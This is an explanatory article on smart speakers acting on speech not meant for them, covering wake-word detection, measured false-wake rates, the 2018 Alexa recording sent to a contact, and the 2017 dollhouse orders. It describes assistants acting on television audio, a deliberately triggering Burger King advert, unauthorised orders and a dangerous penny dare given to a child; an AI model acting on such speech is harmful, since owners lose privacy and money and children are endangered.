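# Voice assistants acting on broadcasts and on speech not meant for them

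## How a voice assistant decides that it has been given a command

A voice assistant is software that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to speech. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. Many people use them through a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with built-in microphones that stays on all day in a kitchen or living room. The microphones pick up the television, the radio and family conversation as well as commands, and the assistant occasionally acts on sounds that were not meant for it.

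In January 2017 a San Diego television station reported on a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and viewers reportedly complained that the presenter's words had set off their own devices. In April 2017 Burger King aired an advertisement that ended with a question to Google's assistant, worded so that speakers in viewers' homes would start describing the Whopper. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge and got a dare to touch a penny to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. In the first two cases, a voice from a television had to pass every test in the device that an owner's voice passes. The penny dare followed a genuine request from a user, and the problem was Alexa's answer.

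The best-documented assistant of the period is Alexa on Amazon's Echo speakers. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues gained full control of a first-generation Echo running October 2019 firmware and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers, so they could follow a request from the microphone to the spoken reply. Amazon's engineers had described Alexa's language processing in 2017. The design had six steps, and Amazon has since rebuilt the later ones around language models.

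| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detection, on the device | All sound in the room | A score; if it is high enough, a stream of audio to the cloud | Did that sound like the wake word? |
| Wake-word check, in the cloud | The start of the stream | A go-ahead, or an instruction to stop | Does a larger detector agree? |
| Transcription | The speech after the wake word | Text | Which words were these? |
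| Intent matching | The text | A known type of request, with its details | What do these words ask for? |
| Choice of answer or action | The request | A spoken answer, or an instruction to some service | What would satisfy the request? |
| Confirmation, for some actions | A reply to the assistant's question | An action, or none | Did somebody say yes? |

### The wake word

The wake word is the word or phrase, such as "Alexa" or "OK Google", that makes a listening device start processing speech as a possible command. Until an Echo detects its wake word, it does not send audio to Amazon. Schönherr and colleagues give privacy as the main reason, since a speaker that uploaded everything would send Amazon every conversation in the house. Lei, Tu and colleagues (2017), in *The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants*, also cite the load that constant uploading would put on the servers. The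 detector therefore has to be small enough to run on the speaker. The model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB, and detection used about half the time of a 1 GHz processor. The detector can recognize little beyond the chosen wake word and the word "Stop", which interrupts a running request.

When someone says "Alexa, order toothpaste", the detector gives the first word a score between 0 and 1 for how certain the match is. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, a score above 0.57 woke the device, which turned on its light and began to encode the audio and send it to Amazon. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, so the light stayed off and the device uploaded nothing. In their tests, Xiaomi's speaker seemed to upload near misses as well, with its light off.

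If the person mumbles, the toothpaste request might score only 0.50, and an Echo in a quiet kitchen would ignore it. When the Echo is playing music or is in a call, the threshold drops to 0.43, so the same mumbled word wakes it. Presumably Amazon lowered the threshold because a device has trouble detecting speech over its own loudspeaker. Reducing false rejection (ignoring speech that the device should accept) usually increases false acceptance (accepting speech that it should ignore), so an Echo is easier to wake by mistake while it is playing a song. A television in the same room does not lower the threshold, because the setting depends on what the Echo itself is playing.

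### The second check in the cloud

The most common mistake a detector this small makes is a false wake, in which the device wakes although nobody said the wake word. To catch false wakes, Amazon's servers run a larger detector over the same sound. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, a technical page for manufacturers who build Alexa into their own products, requires the device to send the wake word, the 500 milliseconds before it (which help to gauge the background noise) and whatever speech follows. If the servers cannot find the wake word in that stream, they discard the utterance and send back an instruction that closes the stream and turns off the light. The page gives "Alex", "Alexis" and "election" as examples of words that might cause a false wake.

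On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues tested, the whole sequence took one or two seconds, and at least a second of household sound had reached Amazon by the end of it. If the larger detector also mistakes the sound for the wake word, the device can send another ten seconds or more. The toothpaste request easily passes both detectors because somebody did say "Alexa".

Schönherr and colleagues date this two-stage system to May 2017, four months after the dollhouse report, but the Echos of that January may already have had it. Amazon's announcement offered the check to other manufacturers' Alexa products, and Lilly, in *Amazon Improves Alexa Wake Word Accuracy To Reduce Unwanted AI Interruptions*, wrote that Amazon's own hardware already used a similar system. Lilly names no source for this, so the date for the Echo remains uncertain. The date matters less than it might seem, because a larger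 detector weeds out words that resemble "Alexa", but a presenter who really says "Alexa" gets past both detectors.

Amazon's servers also look for the wake word in known recordings, such as the company's own commercials. They do this with an acoustic fingerprint, a compact code computed from a recording, which a device can use to recognise that recording when it is played again. The fingerprint does not show whom a speaker meant to address.

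### From sound to a request

A recogniser turns the speech after the wake word into text, such as "order toothpaste". Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Just ASK*, explain how Amazon did this for skills, the add-on functions that outside developers write for Alexa. The recogniser combined a general statistical model of language with a grammar built from the sentences that a skill's developer expected to hear. Such a grammar makes real requests easier to recognise, but it must also bias the transcript towards what people say to Alexa, whatever the microphone picked up.

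The assistant then converts the text into something a computer can execute. Kumar and colleagues compare the result to a function call, in which the *intent* is the function and the *slots* hold its parameters. Their example skill, which tells horoscopes, has one intent, GetHoroscope, with slots for the zodiac sign and the date. Its developer supplies sample sentences, such as a question about the horoscope for a given sign. A fixed matcher recognises every sentence the developer listed. A statistical model handles other phrasings by picking out names and dates, classifying the intent and filling the slots. For the toothpaste, the result would be an intent to buy, with the product in its slot.

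This form has blanks for what somebody wants, but no place to note who wants it or whether the sentence was a quotation, a joke, or part of a conversation between two people. A request can also be as short as one word. One of the model sentences for the horoscope skill is just the sign, so "Leo" is a complete request once the skill is open.

Next the assistant picks a service to handle the request. Alexa handles some requests with its own functions. *SkillVet* (2021), an analysis of the Alexa skill market, describes how Alexa sends others to the skill that fits best and passes the skill's answer back to the user. By 2017 Amazon had also begun to suggest skills for commands that Alexa's own functions could not serve, using statistical matching to find a likely skill from the words of the command. If the result is a spoken answer, the servers send the Echo an MP3 file to play. If it is a change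 to a lamp or a thermostat, the command goes to the manufacturer's servers, which Lei and colleagues found accepted whatever Alexa sent them.

### The confirmation step

Some actions require a confirmation step, in which the assistant asks a question, such as whether to place an order, and somebody must answer before it acts. Skill developers could choose to add one. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user who asks for a cab to "Portland" has to confirm that this means Portland, Oregon.

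For purchases, Alexa named a product and its price and then asked "Should I order it?", as in How-To Geek's example of a $5.99 order of toothpaste. The question works well for catching a wrong product but does little to stop the wrong speaker from confirming the order. iMore's *How to stop Alexa from ordering stuff without your permission* warned that if nobody is home and the television is on, a stray "yes" from the set could complete an order. This scenario is hypothetical, but the design allows it because the reply needs no wake word and can come from anyone.

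In the month of the dollhouse report, Fortune (2017) explained how owners could switch off voice purchasing or require the buyer to say a four-digit code aloud. The code would block an order triggered by a television, but not one placed by a child who had overheard it. Owners also had to find the setting and turn it on themselves, and it covered only purchases.

### Who spoke, and to whom

No step in this sequence checks whether the person was talking to the device or had its owner's permission to command it. Lei and colleagues tested this on an Echo Dot, the small version of the speaker. Volunteers of different ages and backgrounds all got an answer to the same question. The Dot also responded to synthetic voices from laptops, phones and music players, and to commands from a Bluetooth loudspeaker with nobody nearby. The researchers liken the wake word to a password, and it is a weak one,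 because Alexa offered only four choices and came set to "Alexa". The trial was small and covered only one model, but the design would lead one to expect its result. SiliconANGLE (2016) had already reported that a radio broadcast about Alexa set off Echos in listeners' homes, one of which, according to its owner, reset the thermostat to 70 degrees.

Manufacturers chose this openness in part because a smart speaker stands in a shared room and they wanted friends and visitors to be able to use it. Schönherr and colleagues note that voice profiles, which an assistant uses to tell household members apart, personalise music and search results but do not affect whether the speaker wakes. Amazon later added a setting, described in *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, that limits purchases to recognised voices. The setting does not cover digital purchases such as Kindle books, and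 it does not affect lights, locks or questions.

Judging whether a sentence is meant for the device is harder than identifying who said it. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, describe wake-word detection as an approximation of intent, because people can also say the trigger phrase to one another. They treat judging who is being addressed as a separate step that designers have to add. Their company, Attention Labs, develops a system for that step and so has an interest in the argument, but anyone can confirm the premise by talking about Alexa near an Echo.

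Amazon has since changed how Alexa interprets requests. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post by Amazon's chief technology officer, describes the older Alexa as constrained by pattern matching and intent classification. In Alexa+, which Amazon introduced in February 2025, language models interpret casually worded requests and string together several calls to outside services, so that one sentence can book a restaurant table and text the plan to a friend. Wake-word detection has changed less. The Echo speakers released later in 2025 still listen for a wake word. Amazon says they detect it over 50% better, without explaining the measure, and also claims better "conversation detection". A command that Alexa accepts by mistake can now start a longer chain of actions than it could in 2017.

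### Four kinds of failure

A *recognition error* occurs when the device mishears, either by detecting a wake word that nobody said or by mistranscribing the words that follow one. For example, a man tells his wife that "the election is on Tuesday", and a nearby speaker mistakes "election" for its wake word and starts to listen. The fault lies in one of the detectors or in the transcription, and better acoustic models make these errors less common.

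In an *addressee error*, the device recognises the words correctly, but the speaker was talking to someone else. For example, a dinner guest says of her new flat, "I just say 'Alexa, turn off the lights' and the whole place goes dark", and her hosts' Alexa turns off the lights in their dining room. In an *authority error*, the speaker is addressing the device but does not have the owner's permission to command it. An example is a neighbour's child who, while visiting, says "Alexa, order a drum kit" and answers "yes" when Alexa asks for confirmation.

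Addressee errors and authority errors are both forms of *literal treatment*, in which the device recognizes the words correctly and carries them out as a request regardless of who said them, to whom, or in what sense. More accurate recognition prevents neither error. If anything, it makes both happen more consistently, since a perfect detector would catch the dinner guest's "Alexa" every time.

An *answer-selection error* happens later in the sequence, when the assistant correctly recognizes a real request but picks a wrong or harmful answer. For example, someone asks how to get candle wax out of a wool rug, and the assistant reads out a website's tip that involves boiling water and ruins the rug. Checking the voice, or whether the speech was meant for the assistant, would not have prevented this error, because the owner meant to ask the question.

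## Waking on words that only resemble the wake word

A detector that compares a score with a threshold will sometimes wake by mistake, however well engineers train it. People say "Alexa" in many accents, from the next room, or with a tap running, and some of those utterances score low. A few other words sound enough like "Alexa" to score high. If a clearly spoken "a lesson" scores 0.6 and a mumbled "Alexa" scores 0.5, no threshold can accept the "Alexa" and reject "a lesson".

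With a given detector, engineers can reduce false wakes only by making the device miss more commands. In a hypothetical home with thirty commands and two false wakes a day, a stricter threshold might prevent one false wake but leave three commands unanswered. The family would notice all three because someone would have to repeat the command, whereas the only sign of a false wake is often a brief light. Manufacturers that want satisfied customers presumably prefer a looser threshold.

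False wakes also increase with the amount of talk in a house. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played twelve television shows to smart speakers, and the dialogue averaged 131 words a minute. At that rate, four hours of television contain about 31,000 words. If a household watched that much every evening, a detector that erred on only one word in 31,000 would still wake falsely about once an evening.

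Dubois's team and Schönherr's team each counted false wakes at the manufacturers' thresholds. Neither team varied the threshold or counted the real commands a stricter one would miss, so their figures cover only one side of the trade-off between false wakes and missed commands.

### Eleven speakers in a soundproof chamber

Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers from 8 manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. Four were Echo Dots, one for each of Amazon's wake words. The others included a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which runs Microsoft's Cortana. The loudspeaker played 24-hour samples of five television shows, four American newscasts and four collections of recorded speech that engineers use to build speech recognisers. A light sensor on each device's indicator lamp logged every time the lamp lit up.

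The researchers played each sample twice. They then took a ten-second snippet around each moment when a lamp had lit and played it ten more times to confirm that the sound could wake the device. Two reviewers independently watched video of each confirmed case and discarded those in which somebody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" or "computerized".

These are the counts for the speakers with English wake words. The last column gives the cases where the recording contained the actual wake word.

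| Wake word | False wakes: TV shows (120 hours) | False wakes: news (96 hours) | False wakes: speech collections (96 hours) | False wakes: total | Wake word really said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 31 | 22 | 47 | 100 | 6 |
| Computer | 31 | 9 | 40 | 80 | 43 |
| Echo | 18 | 4 | 21 | 43 | 9 |
| Amazon | 38 | 12 | 17 | 67 | 67 |
| OK/Hey Google | 3 | 2 | 18 | 23 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
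| Cortana | 94 | 44 | 60 | 198 | 0 |

The preprint's text gives slightly lower totals than its table, including 99 for "Alexa", 57 for "Amazon" and 16 for Google. The differences match the counts for a set of dinner-party recordings, which the table includes but the text seems to leave out. The journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), reports more than 350 verified triggers, whereas the preprint offered a dataset of more than 1,000, so totals from the two versions are not interchangeable.

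Most of the false wakes came from phrases that a person can recognise as similar to the wake word. "A lesson" woke the Echo Dot listening for "Alexa", "commuter" woke the one listening for "Computer", "OK, cool" woke the Google speaker and "a city" woke the HomePod. Unusual names also caused false wakes, perhaps because the detectors' training data contained few of them. "Eddard", a character in *Game of Thrones*, triggered "Echo", and "Montana" triggered "Cortana". Two sounds other than speech also caused false wakes, with a ringing telephone in *New Girl* triggering "Amazon" and a car horn in *The Simpsons* triggering "Alexa". Such cases must be rare, since about six hours of assorted environmental noise woke none of the speakers.

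About half of these sounds, depending on the wake word, also got past the larger detector in the cloud. Schönherr and colleagues' project page gives two examples from *Game of Thrones*. The words "a letter" passed both detectors as "Alexa". The line "We like some privacy" also woke the device, but the servers rejected it.

The Invoke, which runs Cortana, woke falsely more often than any other speaker, but Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of 197 false wakes. The researchers had to infer this from the device's behavior. They counted a case as accepted if the device stayed active for more than two seconds, gave a spoken answer or showed certain light patterns. A detector on the device that wakes too easily may do little harm if a stricter check in the cloud follows, though the start of each sound is still sent to the company's servers.

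Family talk also differs from television. The dinner-party recordings come closest to a real household, with four people cooking, eating and chatting in a home. "Alexa" had one false wake in 24 hours of these recordings, against 12 in 24 hours of the *CBS Evening News*. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the low overall count at the dinners to there being fewer words than in the other speech collections. But the count was not low for every device, since "Amazon" had ten false wakes at the same dinners and Google's wake words had seven.

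The researchers also tested for gender bias by playing audiobook readings from a collection, two days of women's voices and two days of men's. "Alexa" woke falsely 31 times for the women and 33 times for the men, and the other wake words showed no noteworthy difference. Language mattered more than gender. The Chinese word for "big brother", *dàgē*, often set off "Echo", and the German phrase "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, is easily confused with "Amazon".

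### When somebody really says the wake word

In the newscasts, the Echo Dot set to "Amazon" woke 12 times because it misheard something. It woke another 62 times because someone did say "Amazon", 49 times in news about the company and 13 times in news about the 2019 fires in the Amazon rainforest. A stricter detection threshold would help mainly with the 12 recognition errors, because in the other 62 cases the device heard the word correctly but nobody was addressing it.

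The balance between the two kinds of error depends mostly on how often people say the word in ordinary speech. "Alexa" had 100 false wakes and only 6 cases in which somebody said it, which fits Amazon's aim of choosing a word that people do not normally use. "Computer" is much more common, and 27 of its 43 spoken cases came from a single speech collection that included a newspaper article about IBM. The same episodes of the sitcom *Modern Family* gave "Computer" 9 false wakes and 4 spoken cases in English, but 1 false wake and 13 spoken cases in the German dub. In a German household with that wake word, more of the unintended wakes would come from people talking about computers than from mishearing.

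Dubois and colleagues found that smart speakers also ignore wake words. The subtitles of their twelve shows contained 60 uses of "computer", but only 12 woke an Echo Dot set to that word. Three of four uses of "Amazon" woke the device, and none of four uses of "echo" did. The researchers think the low count for "computer" suggests that Amazon tries to avoid waking the device when the word comes up in passing. That may be right, but the detector may also have given the word too low a score when an actor muttered it under background music. An engineer who tests only whether the detector finds the word would count the other 48 uses as misses, even though a family watching the show would consider the device right to stay silent.

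### False wakes per hour of television

Schönherr's team recorded which sounds wake a speaker, and Dubois and colleagues measured how often false wakes happen. In a laboratory in Boston, they played 134 hours of Netflix shows, a little over a million words, to seven smart speakers in a cabinet, at about the volume of casual conversation. A camera filmed the speakers' lights. When a device lit up, the researchers checked the subtitles for 20 seconds on either side and counted a false wake if the wake word was missing. They played all 134 hours twice and repeated the experiment in London.

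In Boston, the Invoke had the most false wakes, with 54. An older Echo Dot set to "Echo" had 53 and the HomePod 51. The two worst devices averaged 0.40 false wakes per hour across all the shows.

At that rate, a home with four hours of television a day would have 1.6 false wakes a day, or about eleven a week. This is the upper end of what the experiment implies, because the 54 cases count a line once whether it woke the device in one playing or both. If every line had woken it in only one, the average playing would have produced 27 false wakes, or 0.20 an hour. So a home that watches each episode once should expect between 0.8 and 1.6 false wakes a day, assuming the camera caught them all.

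Most Echo owners probably do better, because devices set to "Alexa" were among those with the fewest false wakes. The worst show for that wake word was *Gilmore Girls* on the older Echo Dot, with 0.38 false wakes an hour, and *The L Word* on the newer one, with 0.18. But the speakers also pick up conversation, radio and telephone calls, and the experiment did not measure how many false wakes those add.

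The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 0.95 false wakes per hour, for one device and one show. In the paper, these are the older Echo Dot set to "Echo" and *Riverdale*, but the project page that Dubois and colleagues updated in July 2020 lists the same 0.95 for a Google Home Mini and *The West Wing*. The paper is more reliable here because its abstract pairs 0.95 with 1.43 false wakes per 10,000 words, and both numbers belong to the *Riverdale* entry. In either case, the figure is based on about ten false wakes in eleven hours and is the highest among more than a hundred combinations of device, wake word and show. The average is a better guide to what to expect at home.

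An even higher figure, 19 activations a day, has stayed in circulation longer. It comes from preliminary results that the same team, Dubois and colleagues, published in February 2020, which gave a range of 1.5 to 19. The Independent put "up to 19 times per day" in a headline. The "day" in that figure is 24 hours of continuous playback, which few households have, and 19 in 24 hours is about 0.8 an hour. In its July update, the team wrote that the new findings supersede the old ones because it had improved its analysis. The corrected worst case is just under 10 in 24 hours, about half the headline figure.

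Of the twelve shows, *The West Wing*, in which people talk fast and almost constantly, caused the most false wakes per hour. *Narcos* caused the most per word, although it has the least dialogue. Many of its false wakes came from lines in Spanish, and elsewhere Dubois and colleagues traced several to heavy accents and low voices. They suggest that people who speak English less clearly, or who sit further from the device, may run a higher risk. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence comes from actors rather than from a comparison of real households.

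### The same line, played again

Most false wakes do not happen reliably. When a scene woke a device, Dubois and colleagues replayed it ten more times (twice for the Invoke, because of a service outage). Most of the triggers worked in fewer than a quarter of all the runs, but about a fifth of the Google Home Mini's worked in more than three quarters.

The same phrase can score slightly differently each time it is played, because the loudspeaker and microphone add a little random noise and the detector cuts the audio into short slices that start at slightly different points. A phrase that scores far above the threshold still wakes the device every time, but one that scores right at the threshold may wake it one time and not the next. As a result, an owner who rewinds the programme to show a friend what happened will often get no reaction.

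Schönherr and colleagues kept only triggers that they could confirm on replay, which excluded the flukes that Dubois's team left in. Their triggers therefore seem more repeatable than those of Dubois's team. For the Amazon and Google speakers, around three quarters worked in at least four of ten replays.

The same difference may explain part of a much larger disagreement about the HomePod. Schönherr's team found 9 false wakes for it in 312 hours of audio and ranked it the most robust of the English-language speakers. Dubois's team found 51 in 134 hours, which made it one of the worst. Fewer than a fifth of those 51 were highly repeatable, and Schönherr's team also noted that the HomePod's triggers were unreliable. This would narrow the gap between the two counts but not close it. Apple's software may have changed between the tests, and the rooms and programmes differed. A ranking of speakers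 from either study alone is therefore not very reliable, although both put Cortana at or near the top for false wakes.

Most devices woke less often in the London laboratory than in Boston, and hardly any of the triggers were the same, with no more than five in common for any device. British models may use differently trained detectors, but the cabinets and rooms were different too. The triggers were also so unreliable that even two identical laboratories would not have agreed very well.

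Between November 2019 and February 2020, some scenes that had woken the Echo Dots in most of the early runs largely stopped waking them. This happened less with the other speakers. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon adapts its detector to the voices a device has heard, which would reduce false wakes but could also involve a voice profile of the people in the house. An ordinary software update during that period would produce much the same result, so the cause cannot be determined from this experiment.

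### What happens to the recording

False wakes matter mostly because the device sends sound out of the house. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, half of the HomePod's false wakes lasted four seconds or more, and one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to capture a bank balance or the start of a quarrel. They found no evidence that the speakers record all the time, and the indicator light was a fairly reliable signal. For the Amazon and Google devices, the false wakes seen on camera matched entries in the companies' activity logs more than 96% of the time.

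The companies then kept the audio. When Schönherr and colleagues checked in 2020, Amazon and Google let customers limit storage to 3 or 18 months, and Apple kept recordings for up to 24 months under a random identifier. Owners could find false wakes in Amazon's log under the label "Audio was not intended for Alexa", but they had to pick them out from hundreds of real requests. Few people look, and in an earlier survey of 116 smart speaker owners that the researchers cite, almost half did not know that the companies stored their recordings. In the summer of 2019, the press revealed that employees listened to some recordings to transcribe them, and many companies then paused the practice.

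Consent is also a legal problem. European law requires "data protection by design", and Dubois and colleagues consider it unclear whether a device that records without its user's authorisation complies. They also point out that a false wake can record a guest who, unlike the owner, never accepted the privacy policy. Building a voice profile from such recordings could raise a separate question under Illinois law, which requires companies to get explicit consent before collecting biometric identifiers.

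### The conversation that Alexa sent to Seattle

In May 2018 a false wake led Alexa to share a recording as well as store it. A woman from the Portland area in Oregon, who gave only her first name, Danielle, told KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, that Alexa had sent a private conversation from her home to the phone of one of her husband's employees in Seattle. According to *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her* (Pullen, 2018), the employee had called two weeks earlier and told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately. Her husband did not believe him until the employee mentioned that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors, as Danielle recalls in MediaPost's *Amazon Echo Secretly Records Private Conversation, Sends It To Random Contact*. The employee was in the family's contact list, so the recipient was less random than that headline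 implies.

AP's *Amazon* (2018) reports that Amazon confirmed the recording and blamed an "unlikely" string of events. By Amazon's account, the Echo first misheard a word in the conversation as "Alexa". It then misheard what followed as a request to send a message and asked aloud who should receive it. It matched part of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked whether that name was right, and misheard another part of the conversation as "right".

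For Amazon's account to be true, Alexa must have made four mistakes in a row and asked two questions aloud without anyone in the house noticing. This is possible if the Echo was in another room or its volume was turned down. The employee's call and Amazon's confirmation establish that the recording was made and sent, but Amazon is the only source for the steps that led to it.

The false wake at the start was a recognition error by definition, but the last step may not have been a mishearing. People often say "right", and if one of the couple really said it to the other, the last step was an addressee error, in which the assistant responded to speech meant for someone else.

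Even an unlikely error can happen regularly across many devices. Amazon said in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If, as a rough guess, each one wakes falsely once a day and one false wake in a billion sends a message, a case like Danielle's would happen about every ten days.

### Fewer false wakes without more missed commands

A better wake word can reduce false wakes without a stricter threshold. Schönherr and colleagues recommend using two words, because adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort and makes the phrase less like ordinary speech. In their tests, "Cortana" on its own had more false wakes than "Hey Cortana". Longer phrases don't always do better, though. The short word "Echo" did better than "Hey Cortana", and the HomePod, which had 51 false wakes in Boston, uses a two-word phrase. Companies have also chosen wake words for reasons largely unrelated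 to acoustics. "OK Google" and "Amazon" advertise the company, and "Computer" comes from *Star Trek*.

In April 2020 Google began to let owners adjust how readily its speakers wake. There is still a trade-off between false wakes and missed wake words, but each household can choose its own balance. Someone who lives alone and rarely watches television can use a more sensitive setting than a family that has the news on all evening. Dubois and colleagues recommend that other manufacturers offer the same adjustment, along with a wider choice of wake words.

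Both teams also want the speaker to do more of the checking itself. Google showed in 2019 that a phone could transcribe speech without an internet connection. Schönherr and colleagues imagine a speaker that transcribes what follows the wake word and contacts the cloud only if it finds a command or a question. This would keep the audio from many false wakes inside the house, though not Danielle's conversation if the Echo interpreted part of it as a request to send a message. The speaker would also need a faster processor than the first Echo's, which already spent half its time checking for the wake word.

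These counts all come from 2019 and 2020 devices and software, and Schönherr and colleagues warn that an update to a detector would change them. Amazon's 50% claim for its 2025 speakers can't be used to revise the counts, because it could refer to fewer false wakes, fewer missed commands or a mix of the two.

Owners can prevent all false wakes by pressing the mute button, but this also stops the assistant from responding to commands. In one study that Schönherr and colleagues cite, most participants did not use the button. Some did not trust it, others disliked losing hands-free use, and most preferred to unplug the device.

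## The 2017 television report and the dollhouse orders

The best-known story about Alexa and a television involves an order that a six-year-old placed in Dallas at Christmas 2016 and a remark about her on a San Diego morning show on 5 January 2017. Many retellings treat the two as one event. The evidence for the order is fairly good. The presenter said "Alexa" on air, so any Echo that woke had detected its wake word correctly, but the evidence for what the devices did next is thin.

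### The order in Dallas

Megan and Michael Neitzel received an Echo Dot as a present and set it up in their kitchen. They had not read the manual or switched on a child lock, according to WEIS Radio's *Six-Year-Old Mistakenly Orders $162 Worth of Treats While Chatting With Amazon Echo*. Megan Neitzel recalls in FOX 4's *Girl who order dollhouse with Amazon's Alexa donates it to hospital* (2017) that on Christmas night she got a notice that her order had shipped, although she had ordered nothing that day. She tried to cancel, but it was too late. A KidKraft Sparkle Mansion dollhouse and a four-pound tin of sugar cookies arrived, by most accounts the next day. Reported prices for the dollhouse ranged from $150 to $170.

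Her daughter Brooke at first denied ordering anything, but she admitted that she had asked Alexa about cookies and a dollhouse. Neitzel checked the app, which keeps a written log of requests. CNN (2017) quotes the entry as "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" In NBC DFW's *6-Year-Old Orders Dollhouse, Cookies on Amazon Echo*, Neitzel remembers it as ending in "order me a dollhouse", followed by the KidKraft product and a shipping confirmation. Guthrie's *Dallas child orders a dollhouse and cookies via Alexa* quotes Brooke telling the Dallas station WFAA that she asked for both things, that Alexa said "Do you want this?" and that she said "Yes".

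Saying "get me" rather than "order me" may not have been enough to start a purchase. When the fact-checking site Snopes tried the logged sentence for an article of 7 February 2017, Alexa began shuffling songs by the band Bauhaus. Other phrasings with "get me" produced only apologies. On Snopes's two devices, only the word "order" appeared to lead to an offer, and Alexa then still asked for confirmation. Snopes also could not make it order two products at once. A video of the Neitzels' log seemed to show that the "get me" sentence had failed at Christmas too, with Alexa apologising that it had no answer.

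Adweek reported that Amazon thought the story was "most probably bunk", since the girl would have had to make four mistakes, accidentally requesting and then accidentally confirming each of the two products. The word "bunk" may be Adweek's, because the statement it quotes from Amazon only describes how ordering works. Four accidents in a row would be strange, so Amazon's argument is a reason to doubt that the order was accidental, but a poor one for doubting that there was an order. A six-year-old who wants a dollhouse can ask for one and say "yes" when Alexa offers it without making any mistake.

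The family certainly received a delivery. GeekWire printed the mother's photograph of Brooke with the cookies and the dollhouse, FOX 4 reported that the dollhouse was donated to Medical City Children's Hospital, and KidKraft told Fox News that it had contacted the family. None of this proves that the order went through Alexa, and the family is the main source for that claim. But nobody has offered another explanation for the delivery.

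The simplest explanation that fits the evidence is that Brooke spoke to Alexa more than once, and that the "get me" sentence failed but a later one containing "order" succeeded. Stephen Cobb, a researcher at the security company ESET whom the San Diego station interviewed, gives some support for a longer exchange. In *The Amazon Echo Dot echo effect*, Cobb (2017) writes that the dollhouse was the second product Alexa offered, which suggests that Brooke turned down the first, although he does not explain how he knew this.

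The press accounts don't quote a log entry with Brooke's "yes" or explain how she ordered the cookies, which on Snopes' evidence needed their own request and confirmation. The Snopes test can't completely rule out the "get me" sentence, because Amazon could have changed Alexa's software between Christmas and February.

If Brooke's account is right, the Dallas order was an authority error. She was talking to the device, which understood her and charged her parents. The example is mild, since her mother conceded that the family had never made a rule against ordering. Other reports describe something closer to a misunderstanding. Fox News' *6-year-old accidentally orders high-end treats with Amazon's Alexa* says that Alexa mistook a conversation for an order, which would mean it took a child's game literally. That version does not fit very well with Brooke's memory of being asked whether she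 wanted the item and saying yes.

### The remark in San Diego

Jim Patton and Lynda Martin discussed the story on Thursday 5 January on the morning show of CW6 (call sign XETV), a San Diego station. Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" The station then reported that viewers all over San Diego were complaining that their Echos had tried to order dollhouses. Cobb writes that the phones began ringing as soon as Patton had spoken. Cobb presumably heard this from the station's staff, because the station called ESET only later that morning.

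Patton is the best source on the number of complaints. In The Verge's *Amazon’s Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017), he described a handful of reports of devices attempting an order. He had seen "one other email" and had been told of more, and of calls to the news desk. He did not know how many people were affected, and he did not think any of the orders had gone through.

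The evidence for the San Diego incident consists of some calls and emails, reported by a television station that was itself part of the story. It is still plausible that the broadcast activated some Echos, as a radio programme that discussed Alexa had done in 2016. One user in a forum thread, *News anchor sets off Alexa devices around San Diego ordering unwanted dollhouses*, complained that the video accompanying the station's report had also set off an Echo, but did not mention an attempted order.

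"Tried to order" is also vague. Cobb bought an Echo Dot that weekend and found that Alexa offered to sell him things he had not asked to buy. If he asked which hoverboard was best, it described the top-rated one on Amazon and offered to ship it. A viewer whose Echo started describing a dollhouse could fairly say that it had tried to order one, even if Alexa had not interpreted the broadcast as an order.

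### From attempts to purchases

Within days, reports were describing the attempted orders as purchases. Leininger (2017), in *TV station in San Diego fields complaints*, a CNN story, first says that the devices tried to order and, a paragraph later, that viewers complained the devices "were ordering". Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo’s Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, reports the station's claim that Echos "placed orders", then cites Patton's doubt that any purchase was completed. Next TV's *San Diego Anchor Sends Alexa Devices on Spending Spree* described a "dollhouse-buying binge" and included no such doubt. On 9 January, *Amazon’s Alexa Accidentally Orders a Bunch of Dollhouses* (2017), on the website of the radio host Howard Stern, said that dollhouses were turning up on viewers' doorsteps. Four days later Pullen (2017), in *How to Stop the Amazon Echo From Buying Stuff*, wrote that dollhouse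 sales on Amazon had "mysteriously surged". By February a reader was asking Snopes about hundreds of dollhouses.

Amazon had already denied the surge when Pullen's article appeared. CBS News' *TV news anchor's report accidentally sets off viewers' Amazon's Echo Dots* (2017), published on 10 January, reports that the company said there was no influx of dollhouse orders after the newscast. Adweek, which had earlier reported an uptick in orders, then cited an unnamed source who said the same as Amazon.

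Neither denial included a sales figure. Adweek's source appears to have reasoned from the confirmation step, which made a wave of orders unlikely but doesn't establish how many there were. Amazon could have counted the orders, but it also had an interest in making voice shopping look safe. "No influx" could still be true if there were two or three stray orders. But Snopes looked for a viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse and found none, even though such a viewer could easily have got press attention in January 2017.

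The television report probably activated a few Echos, which may have offered to order a dollhouse, but there is no good evidence that any of them placed an order.

### "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse"

As most outlets quote it, Patton's remark reports a past purchase and contains no command, since "Alexa" is the subject of "ordered". Adding a comma after "Alexa" and changing "ordered" to "order" would make it a command. The difference is even smaller in speech, where the comma is at most a short pause and the final "d" of "ordered" is easy to lose before the "m" of "me".

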